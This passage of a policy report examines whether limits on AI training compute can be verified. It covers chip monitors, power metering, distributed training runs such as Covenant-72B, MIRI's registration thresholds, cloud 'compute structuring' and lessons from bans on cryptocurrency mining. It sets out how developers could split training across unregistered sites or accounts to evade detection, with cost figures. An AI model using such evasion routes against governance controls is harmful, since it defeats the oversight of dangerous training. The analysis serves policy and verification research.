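H is the number of hidden operations. ΔE is the difference between the most and the least energy that the declared work and the chip's idle draw could have used, and e is the least energy that an additional operation could take. The chip must also have had enough free time for the hidden operations.

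The limit turns out to be loose because the energy per operation varies so much. On an Nvidia A100, the researchers measured between 0.79 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on the bit length of the numbers. Even with the format fixed at 16 bits, the cost varied by a factor of two with the values that the chip was multiplying. In the worst case, a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the chip could have done in its declared format over the whole period. (The figure can exceed 1 because a chip performs more operations per second on shorter numbers.)

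The bound fell to 0.059 under the strictest extra conditions, which included rerunning the declared work at the same settings. That would be useful assurance for many purposes, but if the same fraction applied to the firm's eight H100s, it would leave room for about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP in a year, still above MIRI's reporting threshold.

### What the checks require of the owner

All these methods depend on the person who controls the chips. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses readings that pass through the owner's software, which could falsify them. It can be trusted only with a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function built into or attached to the chip that reports on its use and resists tampering. They specify that the monitor must read the sensors by a route the owner cannot alter, that it must sign the readings with a key stored in the hardware so that nobody can replace or replay them, and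 that the chip must start only the approved version of the monitoring software.

Today's chips fall short of this because, according to Kimpson and colleagues, the necessary tamper-resistant routes and certified monitoring software do not exist yet. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) looks for evidence that does not depend on trusted parts, by giving the chip small tasks and timing them. Changes in timing can reveal that the chip is busy with something else, but someone still has to send the tasks and receive the answers.

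A sensor on the power cable does not rely on the owner's software, but it requires access to the room. Gargiulo and Kulp think the authority would probably also have to watch the site continuously. Faster sensors also make the privacy problem worse. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals of this kind to recover a neural network's structure and parameters, and to reconstruct text that users had typed.

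Traffic recording is the most demanding method because it works only if every piece of data that leaves the site passes through the device. Somebody therefore has to guard the building, inspect the cables and check what people carry in and out. Cankaya and colleagues assume this physical monitoring is in place and don't try to work out how to provide it. Their device would prevent a hidden job's results from leaving unrecorded, but it would not stop the job from running. The owner also has to store the original data for as long as the rules require and produce them on request. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat a refusal as a violation in itself, though this works only against owners the verifier already knows about.

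The expense is a far greater burden for a small owner. The working draft on low-trust verification sets a cost target of less than 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For the firm's $250,000 server, that is $25,000 or $2,500. Neither sum would pay for a guard, and the smaller one might not cover many visits by an inspector. A data centre with 10,000 such servers can spread the cost of one fence and one team across all of them. Even at the large sites they have in mind, Baker and colleagues expect owners to be able to get round the technical methods until much more research has been done.

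Metering the power supply to a whole site needs the least access of any method. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre and searched its power draw for the once-a-second rhythm of training. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their program found at least 96 per cent of training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second.

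The same signal seems unlikely to help an authority find servers it doesn't know about. Electricity companies typically record a customer's consumption every 15 minutes to an hour, which is too infrequent to show the rhythm. In the simulation, one training run accounted for up to 90 per cent of the AI load, whereas a private server shares its supply with lights, lifts and refrigerators. The method also detects any load with a similar cycle, and it could miss training on a single chip, which doesn't pause to communicate with other chips. Nobody has yet tried it on measurements from a real data centre or an office building.

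These checks cannot cover an unregistered machine, because no inspector has clamped a sensor to its cable or recorded its normal work, and its owner has made no declaration that could be false. Suppose the firm registers one server, uses it only for rendering, and trains on a second, undeclared one. Every record from the first server is true, so the share of false records, f, is zero. The chance of finding a false record, 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, is then also zero, however many samples the authority takes.

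## Training split across many small sites or accounts

A limit on cluster size does not limit how many clusters can work on one model. Suppose ten firms in different towns each own 16 H100s. None is above MIRI's registration line, but together they have 160 chips. MIRI's draft treats chips that work on a job together over a network as a single cluster, so the firms would break the rule as soon as they trained a model jointly. An inspector who visited one firm would still find a permitted number of chips, and would have to prove that those chips were working with others elsewhere.

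Large companies may also divide training between sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* illustrates a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, all far too big to hide. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes communities that train models together over the internet, and Rahman examines a developer that secretly sets up many small sites. A register of clusters could miss both the communities and the secret sites.

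### How separate sites train one model

In data-parallel training, each site trains its own complete copy of the model on different text, and the sites average their corrections after every step. The fast cables in a data centre carry the corrections in less than a second. An internet connection takes much longer:

t = 2 × N × b / w

One exchange takes t = 2Nb/w seconds, where N is the number of parameters, b the number of bits in each correction, and w the connection speed in bits per second. The 2 is there because each site both sends and receives. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, one exchange of 32-bit corrections over a 60 Mbit/s connection would take about eight days. Training took roughly 235,000 steps, and with one exchange per step, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the total at 5,000 years.

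DiLoCo, a training method that Google researchers published in 2023, makes these exchanges less frequent. Each site trains alone for many steps, then shares the total change to its parameters with the others. If the sites share every 500 steps instead of every step, they send 500 times less data. The researchers found only a small loss of performance at that interval.

Training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and the average of several good changes can be worse than any one of them. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, n sites need 1.5^(log₈ n) times the compute of a single data centre. Epoch AI calculates that 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute, although nobody has yet trained a model on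 nearly that many.

Sites can also compress what they send. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each site divided its changes into blocks of 4,096 values and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each value took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, which reduced a block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of about 146. The sites kept track of what they left out and added it to later messages. Because they also exchanged data only every 30 steps, they sent roughly 4,400 times less than if they had shared uncompressed corrections at every step.

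Data-parallel training works only if each site has enough memory for the whole model. Pipeline parallelism avoids this requirement by giving each site a few of the model's layers, so a gaming card can help train a model many times too large for its memory. The sites have to communicate constantly, however, because each one passes intermediate results to the next for every batch of text.

### The largest documented runs

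Covenant-72B is the largest openly documented run of this kind by compute. Lidin and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Anyone with suitable hardware could join. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, with an average of 17 in each round. The sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging data, so their chips were training 94.5 per cent of the time.

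Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, compared with 65.6 per cent for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text. It did worse on two tests of common sense, scoring 80.6 per cent against 84.3 on HellaSwag and 75.9 against 80.4 on WinoGrande. Lidin and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't controlled, because the models differ in training data and methods. LLaMA 2 also dates from 2023, as Clark notes in *ImportAI 449*, so Covenant-72B benefited from almost three more years of research.

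An earlier run shows that a large distributed training run can still produce a weak model. Consilience 40B was the largest distributed pre-training run up to that time, according to Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche*. When Lidin and colleagues tested a version of it, it scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, about the score expected from guessing among four answers. Nous Research describes the run as proof that the method works and says it will now concentrate on quality.

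Each Covenant participant needed at least eight B200s, which together have the computing power of about 18 H100s, so every site was large enough to need registration under MIRI's draft. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run for the company Pluralis Research in which smaller machines did most of the computing. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, most of them with consumer graphics cards, helped to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The network was 63 per cent as efficient as H100s in one place, and the model's error stayed close to that of a centralised reference run.

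The network processed about 170,000 tokens a second, which is 8.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by the standard formula. About 30 H100s at 30 per cent utilisation could do the same. Hundreds of volunteers and a few company-run machines together matched a cluster only twice MIRI's limit.

In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes a pipeline-parallel test of a 100-billion-parameter model. The test used 48 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, across five American data centres, and trained at about 65 per cent of the speed of chips in one place. The run stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens. At its average speed of 9,000 tokens a second, two trillion tokens would have taken seven years. The paper is the developer's own account of a system test, and the company did not finish the model.

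| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Participants or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 sites with eight H100s each |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants only |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 17 sites at a time, with at least eight B200s each |
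| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer cards |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 single A100s |

All of these runs except Orion-100B exceeded 10²² FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft would require a report. Covenant-72B reached almost half the level at which the draft would ban a run.

### How far internet training could grow

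In December 2025, the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest centralised ones. Their compute had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculates that internet training would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held, but doubts that they will continue. It expects bandwidth to be a smaller obstacle than finding enough chips.

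To estimate how many chips a network could attract, Epoch AI looks at two earlier projects. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A training network of that size could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's mining network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same amount spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these cases, Epoch AI concludes that training networks that run over the internet could become 30 to 3,000 times larger but probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

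That is reassuring if a regulator cares only about frontier models. But at Folding@home's peak speed, a network would take five days to exceed MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per training run. Even with heavy losses from splitting the work, it would take only weeks.

### MIRI's memory amendment

In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposed a second trigger for registration, based on accelerator memory (the memory attached to AI chips). A cluster would be covered if it had more computing power than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

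At 16 bytes per parameter, a site with 1,280 gigabytes of memory can hold a model with 80 billion parameters. Under the original definition, an owner could hold a much larger model without registering by choosing older chips that are slow but have plenty of memory. The table shows how many chips of each type fit under the two limits.

| Chip | Memory per chip (GB) | Chips allowed by speed | Chips allowed by memory |
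|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 141 | 16 | 9 |
| B200 | 192 | 7 | 6 |
| A100 (80 GB version) | 80 | 50 | 16 |

The amendment changes little for owners of B200s, because the limit on speed already kept them to seven chips. It affects owners of A100s much more. The visual-effects firm's eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, half the new limit, and a server with eight H200s would also stay below it.

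MIRI claims that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the developer to use five times as many sites. It gave these figures in a summary before Rahman published the full report in May. The report estimates what a hidden network could do under the original rule.

His simulator multiplies the compute that the chips perform by two fractions:

E = C × η × χ

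E is the compute that an efficient run in one data centre would need to produce an equally good model, and C is the compute that the separate sites perform. η is the fraction that remains after the losses from splitting the work. Most of this loss usually comes from averaging changes from many sites, while compression loses only about 1 per cent. χ is the fraction that remains after the loss from using a model too small for the amount of text it is trained on, as happens when memory is short. In a run across 34 sites, η is 0.37 and χ is 0.625, so E is only 23 per cent of C.

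The next table gives the cheapest arrangements Rahman found, assuming ordinary 100 Mbit/s connections and up to two years of training. The run sizes already account for η.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent efficient run (FLOP) | Over 1,280 GB per site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
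| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | No |

The memory limit would disrupt the two middle arrangements but not the smallest or the largest, whose sites each have 16 H100s with exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. The rule applies only above that amount, so MIRI's claimed effects can't hold for runs of every size. For example, two unregistered sites could still exceed the 10²⁴ limit for the same $1.6 million.

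The largest arrangement needs less memory per site because each pair of sites shares one model. Better pipeline parallelism would weaken the memory limit further. Rahman's estimates are least certain here because he extrapolated from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters. Under his cautious assumptions, a 2,000-site network with eight sites sharing each model would lose about half its useful compute.

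*The Closing Window* (2026) considers what states could do if a memory limit were not enough. They could lower the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, which would make tracking harder and more intrusive. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or give the job to intelligence agencies.

Rahman doubts that monitoring or restricting internet traffic would work. Each site in a run above 10²⁵ FLOP would need less than 40 Mbit/s, while the average American upload speed is 57 Mbit/s, and encryption hides the content of the traffic. Limiting connections to 10 Mbit/s would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run from $31 million to $2.8 billion, but a state would have to slow down everyone's internet to do it. Rahman puts more trust in tracking chips, because a distributed run wastes so much compute that it needs more chips in total.

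### Could such a network stay secret?

MIRI argues that a hidden network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that its owner could never be sure nobody would reveal it. Rahman's largest example has 4,706 sites, but frontier runs in late 2025 were already five times larger, so a network that tried to match them might well need tens of thousands of sites.

Splitting training across thousands of sites makes it very likely that an authority will find at least one. If the authority has a 1 per cent chance of discovering any given site in a year, its chance of finding at least one of n sites is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That chance is nearly 100 per cent for 4,706 sites, 29 per cent for 34 and 2 per cent for two. Finding one site may also lead inspectors to the rest through payments, purchase records or the data it exchanges.

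A handful of trusted employees could run two sites with 32 H100s between them, so MIRI's claim is much weaker for runs just above its own 10²⁴ limit. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. A state that organised the network could select staff for loyalty and punish those who talked.

The initial search for existing chips would not rule out even the largest network, which would need about 75,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly a million chips to remain unaccounted for after such a search.

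Open networks can be easy to find but would be hard to stop. Pluralis and Covenant recruited participants in public, so anyone could have known about their runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that decentralised training has no off-switch because there is no single point of control for a regulator to target. It also cites Mueller, a sceptic who regards AI compute as "just distributed computing" and thinks that governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over all distributed computing.

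The runs so far have been only partly decentralised. In the Pluralis run, one central service admitted every machine and issued short-lived credentials, so the company could exclude a participant by not renewing them. Covenant's participants exchanged data through storage from one company, Cloudflare. An authority with power over either company could have interrupted the run that relied on it, at least until the organisers found a replacement.

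### Splitting a run across rented accounts

A developer can also divide a training run between cloud accounts. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) calls this compute structuring and compares it to splitting a large bank deposit into several small ones so that the bank does not have to report it. The developer might run the parts at the same time, or one after another, with each job continuing from the previous job's partly trained model. It might also disguise training as other work.

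Seferis and Fist's solution assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can support frontier training. These companies would identify their customers, record how much compute and network capacity each job used, and share reports on large jobs with each other or a regulator. Seferis and Fist also assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. They consider it enough to make an undetected run take three years or more, because other models would have overtaken the resulting model by then.

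Detection would have two stages. First, the provider would flag a job as possible training if its total operations, speed or internal network capacity exceeded a set limit. If the law regulated runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit for one job might be 10²⁴ FLOP, to catch parts as small as a hundredth of the total. The provider or regulator would then add up all of a customer's possible training jobs, including those at other providers, combining jobs that follow one another and simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data. If the total exceeded the legal threshold, someone would inspect.

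Disguising a training run does not help much against this kind of accounting. A customer can add misleading activity, but this only increases the total, because the operations that training requires still have to run. Spreading the run over time doesn't help either, because the total stays the same.

Seferis and Fist reason through these cases but do not test the method on real cloud records, and they acknowledge that it would fail if simultaneous jobs hardly needed to communicate. They rely on experiments with models of up to a billion parameters and expect the traffic to remain noticeable even after a thousandfold reduction. Covenant-72B, which is 72 times larger than the largest of those models, was later trained with about 4,400 times less traffic. The method also depends on knowing who the customer is, since it adds up jobs under one identity.

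Seferis and Fist's approach would be harder to apply at MIRI's thresholds. With the same hundredfold margin, a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would require providers to examine jobs from 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can reach in about a week. Many companies outside the top ten can rent out that much compute. Seferis and Fist accept frequent false alarms because few customers can afford frontier training, but many ordinary customers run jobs of 10²² FLOP.

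Privately owned machines are outside the system. A bank can report a series of small deposits because the money passes through its accounts, but no intermediary sees what the visual-effects firm does on its own server.

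## What bans on private cryptocurrency mining achieved

Governments have seldom tried to stop people from running a particular computation on their own machines. The main exception is cryptocurrency mining. Like AI training, it needs specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and a private owner can do it in an ordinary building.

Bitcoin miners compete to add the next block of payments to a public ledger. Each machine runs guesses through a cryptographic hash function until one gives a low enough result, and the winner receives newly created coins. The network's hashrate is the total number of guesses it makes per second, usually given in exahashes (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses. The software adjusts the difficulty so that a new block appears about every ten minutes, however many machines take part. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining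 Industry Report* (2025), miners moved from ordinary processors to GPUs and then, from 2013, to ASICs, which are chips built for this one calculation. Most miners now work through a pool, a service that divides the guessing and shares the rewards.

### China's ban of 2021

China had more Bitcoin mining than any other country when its government announced a ban in May 2021. The ban took effect in September, according to *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023). The government's stated aim was to burn less coal, but coal prices were also rising and it was tightening its control of electronic payments. Provinces did at least some of the enforcement. Fred Thiel, head of the American mining company Marathon Digital, said in The Information's *China's Bid to Squash Bitcoin Mining on the Move* that several had formally announced shutdowns.

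Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, reports that world hashrate fell by 38 per cent in June 2021. This was roughly China's share at the time, which suggests that Chinese miners stopped at about the same time. Many of the machines soon started again elsewhere. Trucks carried them into Kazakhstan, where mining companies received many calls from Chinese owners. Between April and August, Kazakhstan's share of world mining rose from 8.2 to 18.1 per cent, and that of the United States from 16.8 to 35.4 per cent. By December, world hashrate had almost returned to its level before the ban.

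*The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) attributes this recovery to how Bitcoin pays miners. The network issues the same number of coins however much mining takes place, so a machine's income depends on its share of the total hashrate. When 38 per cent of the hashrate disappears, each remaining machine earns about 61 per cent more (1/0.62 ≈ 1.61) if the price of Bitcoin stays the same. A national ban therefore encourages miners in other countries to expand and raises the income of anyone who keeps mining secretly within the country.

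If the Chinese government mainly wanted to burn less coal at home, the departure of mining machines did not work against that aim. However, some research suggests that the move worsened Bitcoin's global environmental footprint.

### How much mining remained in China

The best-known estimates of where mining takes place come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF). Bitcoin's ledger doesn't record where miners are, but a mining pool can see the internet address each miner connects from. Up to four pools converted these addresses into national totals and sent the totals to the CCAF, which assumed that the rest of the network had the same distribution. The pools in its sample accounted for 32 to 38 per cent of world hashrate.

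Miners can mislead the pool about their location by connecting through a virtual private network (VPN) or a proxy server in another country. In August 2021, Ireland and Germany each appeared to have more than 4 per cent of world mining, although Rauchs found little or no evidence of growth there.

China's measured share of world hashrate fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22.3 per cent in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) describes it as unlikely that miners found or built so many hidden sites in a month. More probably, many had kept working behind foreign proxies and switched to Chinese ones once they felt safer. They had a financial reason to switch, because the delay from a distant proxy reduces a miner's rewards. The zero was therefore largely due to miners masking their location. The fall in world hashrate is better evidence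 that many miners did stop, because a proxy changes a miner's apparent location without changing the total.

The CCAF last updated its map with figures for January 2022, and its 2024 survey of mining companies collected no hashrate data from China. Later estimates come from Hashrate Index, which belongs to Luxor, a company that sells services to miners. According to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), Hashrate Index combines pool data with sales of mining machines and the software they run. Its figures are therefore only roughly comparable with the CCAF's.

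| Date | China's estimated share | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | CCAF |
| Highest month, April–September 2021 | 44.0% | CCAF |
| July–August 2021 | 0% | CCAF |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | CCAF |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | CCAF |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | Hashrate Index |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | Hashrate Index |

The 44 per cent figure comes from *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025), which used the ban as a natural experiment. China's share has fallen by almost three-quarters since then, but The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* (2021) reported that it was already falling before the crackdown, so the ban may not explain the whole decline.

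Bitcoin mining in China continues on a very large scale despite the ban. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) puts it at about 115 EH/s. Industry sources quoted in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025) equated 100 EH/s with about 400,000 machines and 1.3 GW of power. At that ratio, China would have about 460,000 machines running and drawing 1.5 GW, enough to power about 1.5 million H100s at 1 kW each. Electricity companies could hardly overlook a load of that size, so some officials may be tolerating it. *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (South China Morning Post, 2025) links the recovery to cheap electricity and a boom in data centres in some energy-rich provinces.

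Harper's sources were describing a crackdown in Xinjiang in December 2025, whose effect is disputed. Jack Jianping Kong, a former co-chair of the machine maker Canaan, announced that world hashrate had dropped by about 100 EH/s, or 8 per cent, in a day. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) puts the real loss at about 20 EH/s. The loss is hard to measure partly because analysts infer hashrate from how quickly blocks appear, which depends partly on chance. The network finds about 144 blocks a day, with a standard deviation of about 12, or 8 per cent, so hashrate can appear to drop by 8 per cent from one day to the next even if no machines have been switched off.

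Comparison with Kazakhstan also makes it harder to attribute China's decline to its ban alone. Kazakhstan never banned mining outright, but it raised taxes, rationed electricity and pursued unregistered miners. Its share fell from 13.2 per cent in January 2022 to about 1.6 per cent in mid-2026, a steeper decline than China's over the same period. Power shortages contributed to Kazakhstan's decline, so the comparison doesn't prove that registration works better than prohibition. In Venezuela, estimated hashrate rose from 5 to 6 EH/s in the quarter when the government reaffirmed a total ban. Philpot cites a specialist who believes that the state itself runs most of the country's mining, so the national total may reveal little about private owners.

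### How Malaysia finds illegal miners

Malaysia has published more figures on its searches than China has. Its police and its national electricity company, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), mainly pursue miners who steal power. TNB identified 13,827 premises where miners were stealing power between 2020 and August 2025 and put its losses at RM4.57 billion ($1.1 billion), according to The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025). The average loss was about RM330,000 per site.

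Thieves typically bypass the meter with a cable, so the electricity company supplies more power to a neighbourhood than the meters there record. TNB has introduced smart-meter monitoring and a database of suspect premises. The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) describes drones that detect unexpected heat and police with handheld sensors that detect irregular power use. Constitutional law may restrict these methods in some countries. Some leads come from residents who complain about strange bird noises, which are recordings that miners play to cover the sound of their machines. Miners also move between empty shops and deserted houses to avoid discovery.

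In July 2026, police in the state of Johor raided three houses and a shop-house and seized 71 mining machines, according to Malay Mail's *Johor police arrest three, seize 71 Bitcoin mining machines* (2026). The group had operated for about a month and had taken electricity worth RM67,502. Police estimated that it could make RM80,000 to RM100,000 a month. Paying for the electricity would have left RM12,500 to RM32,500, so most of the profit came from theft. Police are investigating the case as mischief and tampering with electrical installations.

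Between 2022 and May 2026, Malaysian authorities seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids and made 629 arrests, according to ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). That is about 25 machines per raid, which would draw about 80 kW if each used as much power as the Xinjiang machines (about 3.25 kW). Smaller sites are also detectable. In the 18 months to June 2026, Johor police raided 16 premises and found 158 machines, or about ten per site, which would draw roughly 32 kW.

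Thousands of raids have not ended the electricity theft. *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (Malay Mail, 2026) reports a government estimate of current losses of RM700 million a year, only slightly below the average of about RM800 million implied by TNB's earlier total. Nobody knows how many sites remain undiscovered, so the number of raids doesn't show what share of illegal miners the authorities catch.

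### The American attempt to require reports

In late January 2024, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, tried to collect information about miners without restricting them. It launched a compulsory emergency survey of mining companies' electricity use. The Sierra Club (2024), an environmental organisation, supported the survey because grid operators lacked data on this new demand and Bitcoin mining had already raised electricity prices and reliability risks in Texas.

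The mining company Riot Platforms and an industry association, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued on 22 February. Fortune's *Department of Energy drops emergency survey of Bitcoin miners after legal backlash* (2024) reports that they soon won a 14-day delay to the reporting deadline. On 1 March, the government agreed to end the survey and destroy the information it had collected.

The association objected that the EIA was demanding sensitive business information under threat of criminal penalties and planned to publish it, according to Disruption Banking's *The U.S. Department of Energy and Energy Information Administration Agree to Discontinue* (2024). The main legal complaint, as the plaintiffs' lawyers describe it in New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Persuades Energy Dept. to Halt Unlawful Emergency Demand* (2024), was that the White House budget office had approved the survey as an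 emergency without evidence that the normal procedure would cause public harm.

Because the parties settled, the case set no precedent on whether the government may require owners of computing hardware to report. But it suggests that a register of AI chips would be safer from legal challenge if it rested on a clear statute, followed the ordinary procedure and kept owners' answers confidential. The miners who sued were identifiable companies, unlike the owner of an undeclared server.

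### What carries over to AI training

Some features of mining make it easier to suppress than training. Electricity accounts for most of a miner's running costs, so miners are tempted to steal it and gather where it is cheap. The visual-effects firm's eight H100s, running all year at 10.2 kW, would use about 89,000 kWh. At 15 cents per kWh, that costs about $13,000, or 5 per cent of the server's price, so the firm would have little reason to bypass its meter. If it paid its bill, investigators looking for stolen electricity would not find it. It would also use only about an eighth as much power as the average raided site in Malaysia.

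Miners earn money only while their machines run, and each month of running gives the authorities another chance to find them. If the chance of discovery is 5 per cent a month, a mine that operates for five years has a 95 per cent chance of being found, while a three-month training run has a 14 per cent chance. Training runs lose this advantage if the legal limit is high enough that breaking it takes years. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 16 H100s would take two years even on MIRI's optimistic assumptions, and would have a 71 per cent chance of being found.

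A mining machine is also better evidence of how it is being used than an AI server. Police who find an ASIC running know what its owner is doing because it has practically no use except mining, whereas an inspector who finds H100s still has to establish what they are for. Training also leaves no public record. Outsiders could see from Bitcoin's ledger within weeks that China's crackdown had cut world hashrate, but a government that banned small-scale training would have no comparable total to watch.

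Other differences make AI training easier to regulate than mining. AI hardware costs far more to set up, which keeps out many small operators who could afford a few mining machines. Training also requires skills that a miner doesn't need. When some miners obey a ban, the rest automatically earn more, which isn't true of AI developers, although they may gain from having fewer competitors.

AI chips may not be easier to control just because they come from fewer sellers. In the Cambridge survey, three manufacturers accounted for over 99 per cent of mining hardware, and Bitmain alone for 82 per cent, yet Chinese miners could still get machines. Canaan, the smallest of the three, earned 2.8 per cent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 per cent in 2024, according to Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*. Having few sellers helps a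 state only if the state makes them record buyers and refuse some sales, both at home and abroad.

Relocation is also a bigger problem for a ban on AI training than for a ban on mining. A miner who leaves stops drawing power from the local grid, but a developer who moves abroad can train the same model there and send it back as a file. Unlike a mining ban, a national ban on training therefore needs cooperation from other countries.

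The value of a partial success also depends on the goal. The burden that mining places on a grid is roughly proportional to its scale, so a ban that removes 70 per cent of mining achieves about 70 per cent of its purpose. Restrictions on training could be similarly useful if the aim were to slow research or reduce the number of risky projects, but they would offer much less protection if one dangerous model were enough to cause a catastrophe. If ten groups wanted to train such a model and a ban had an independent 70 per cent chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping all ten would be about 3 per cent.

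## What a rule can do when use cannot be verified

A government that can't tell whether a private server is training a model has four main options, which the table lists from mildest to most severe. It could exempt small-scale training from its rules. It could permit the training and prepare for the harm a dangerous model might do. It could limit how much hardware a person may own, so that even a dishonest owner could achieve little. Or it could forbid owners to run their chips until they show the use is lawful.

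| Rule | What the visual-effects firm may do with its eight H100s | What the authority has to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt small-scale training | Anything otherwise lawful | Nothing |
| Permit it and prepare for harm | Anything otherwise lawful | The harm itself, such as a cyberattack or an outbreak |
| Limit the hardware | Anything otherwise lawful, if the limit is eight chips or more | Chips above the limit |
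| Forbid operation until the owner shows compliance | Nothing until the authority is satisfied | Chips running without clearance |

Most proposals combine two of these options by setting a threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the approach as requiring inspectors to verify all compute above the threshold. Everything below it is exempt.

### The underground exemption of 1963

Nuclear negotiators faced a similar problem between 1958 and 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to ban all nuclear tests. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) traces the technical side of those talks, which ended in a ban that left out underground tests. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and seismologists could not always distinguish the two with the instruments of the time.

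A report by scientists, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, estimated that 20 to 100 continental earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from deep explosions of about five kilotons. Instruments couldn't locate each one exactly, so inspectors would have had to search 100 to 200 square kilometres around it. CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* predicted that unidentified tremors would prompt as many as 100 demands for inspection a year.

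By early 1963 Moscow was offering three inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy magazine, points out that both numbers were political judgements rather than results from seismology. Each government had to judge how much uncertainty to accept, given that inspectors might also spy. Officials in the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

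By a rough calculation, better seismology would have done more to help inspectors catch secret tests than raising the number of inspections from three to seven. Suppose that 100 suspicious tremors occur in a year and five of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit one, three inspections have a 14 per cent chance of catching at least one test and seven have a 31 per cent chance. If better seismology cut the number of suspicious tremors to 20, including the five tests, three inspections would have a 60 per cent chance.

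Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections on 2 July, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. Negotiators then left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspections, and agreed on 25 July after only 12 days of negotiations (JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*).

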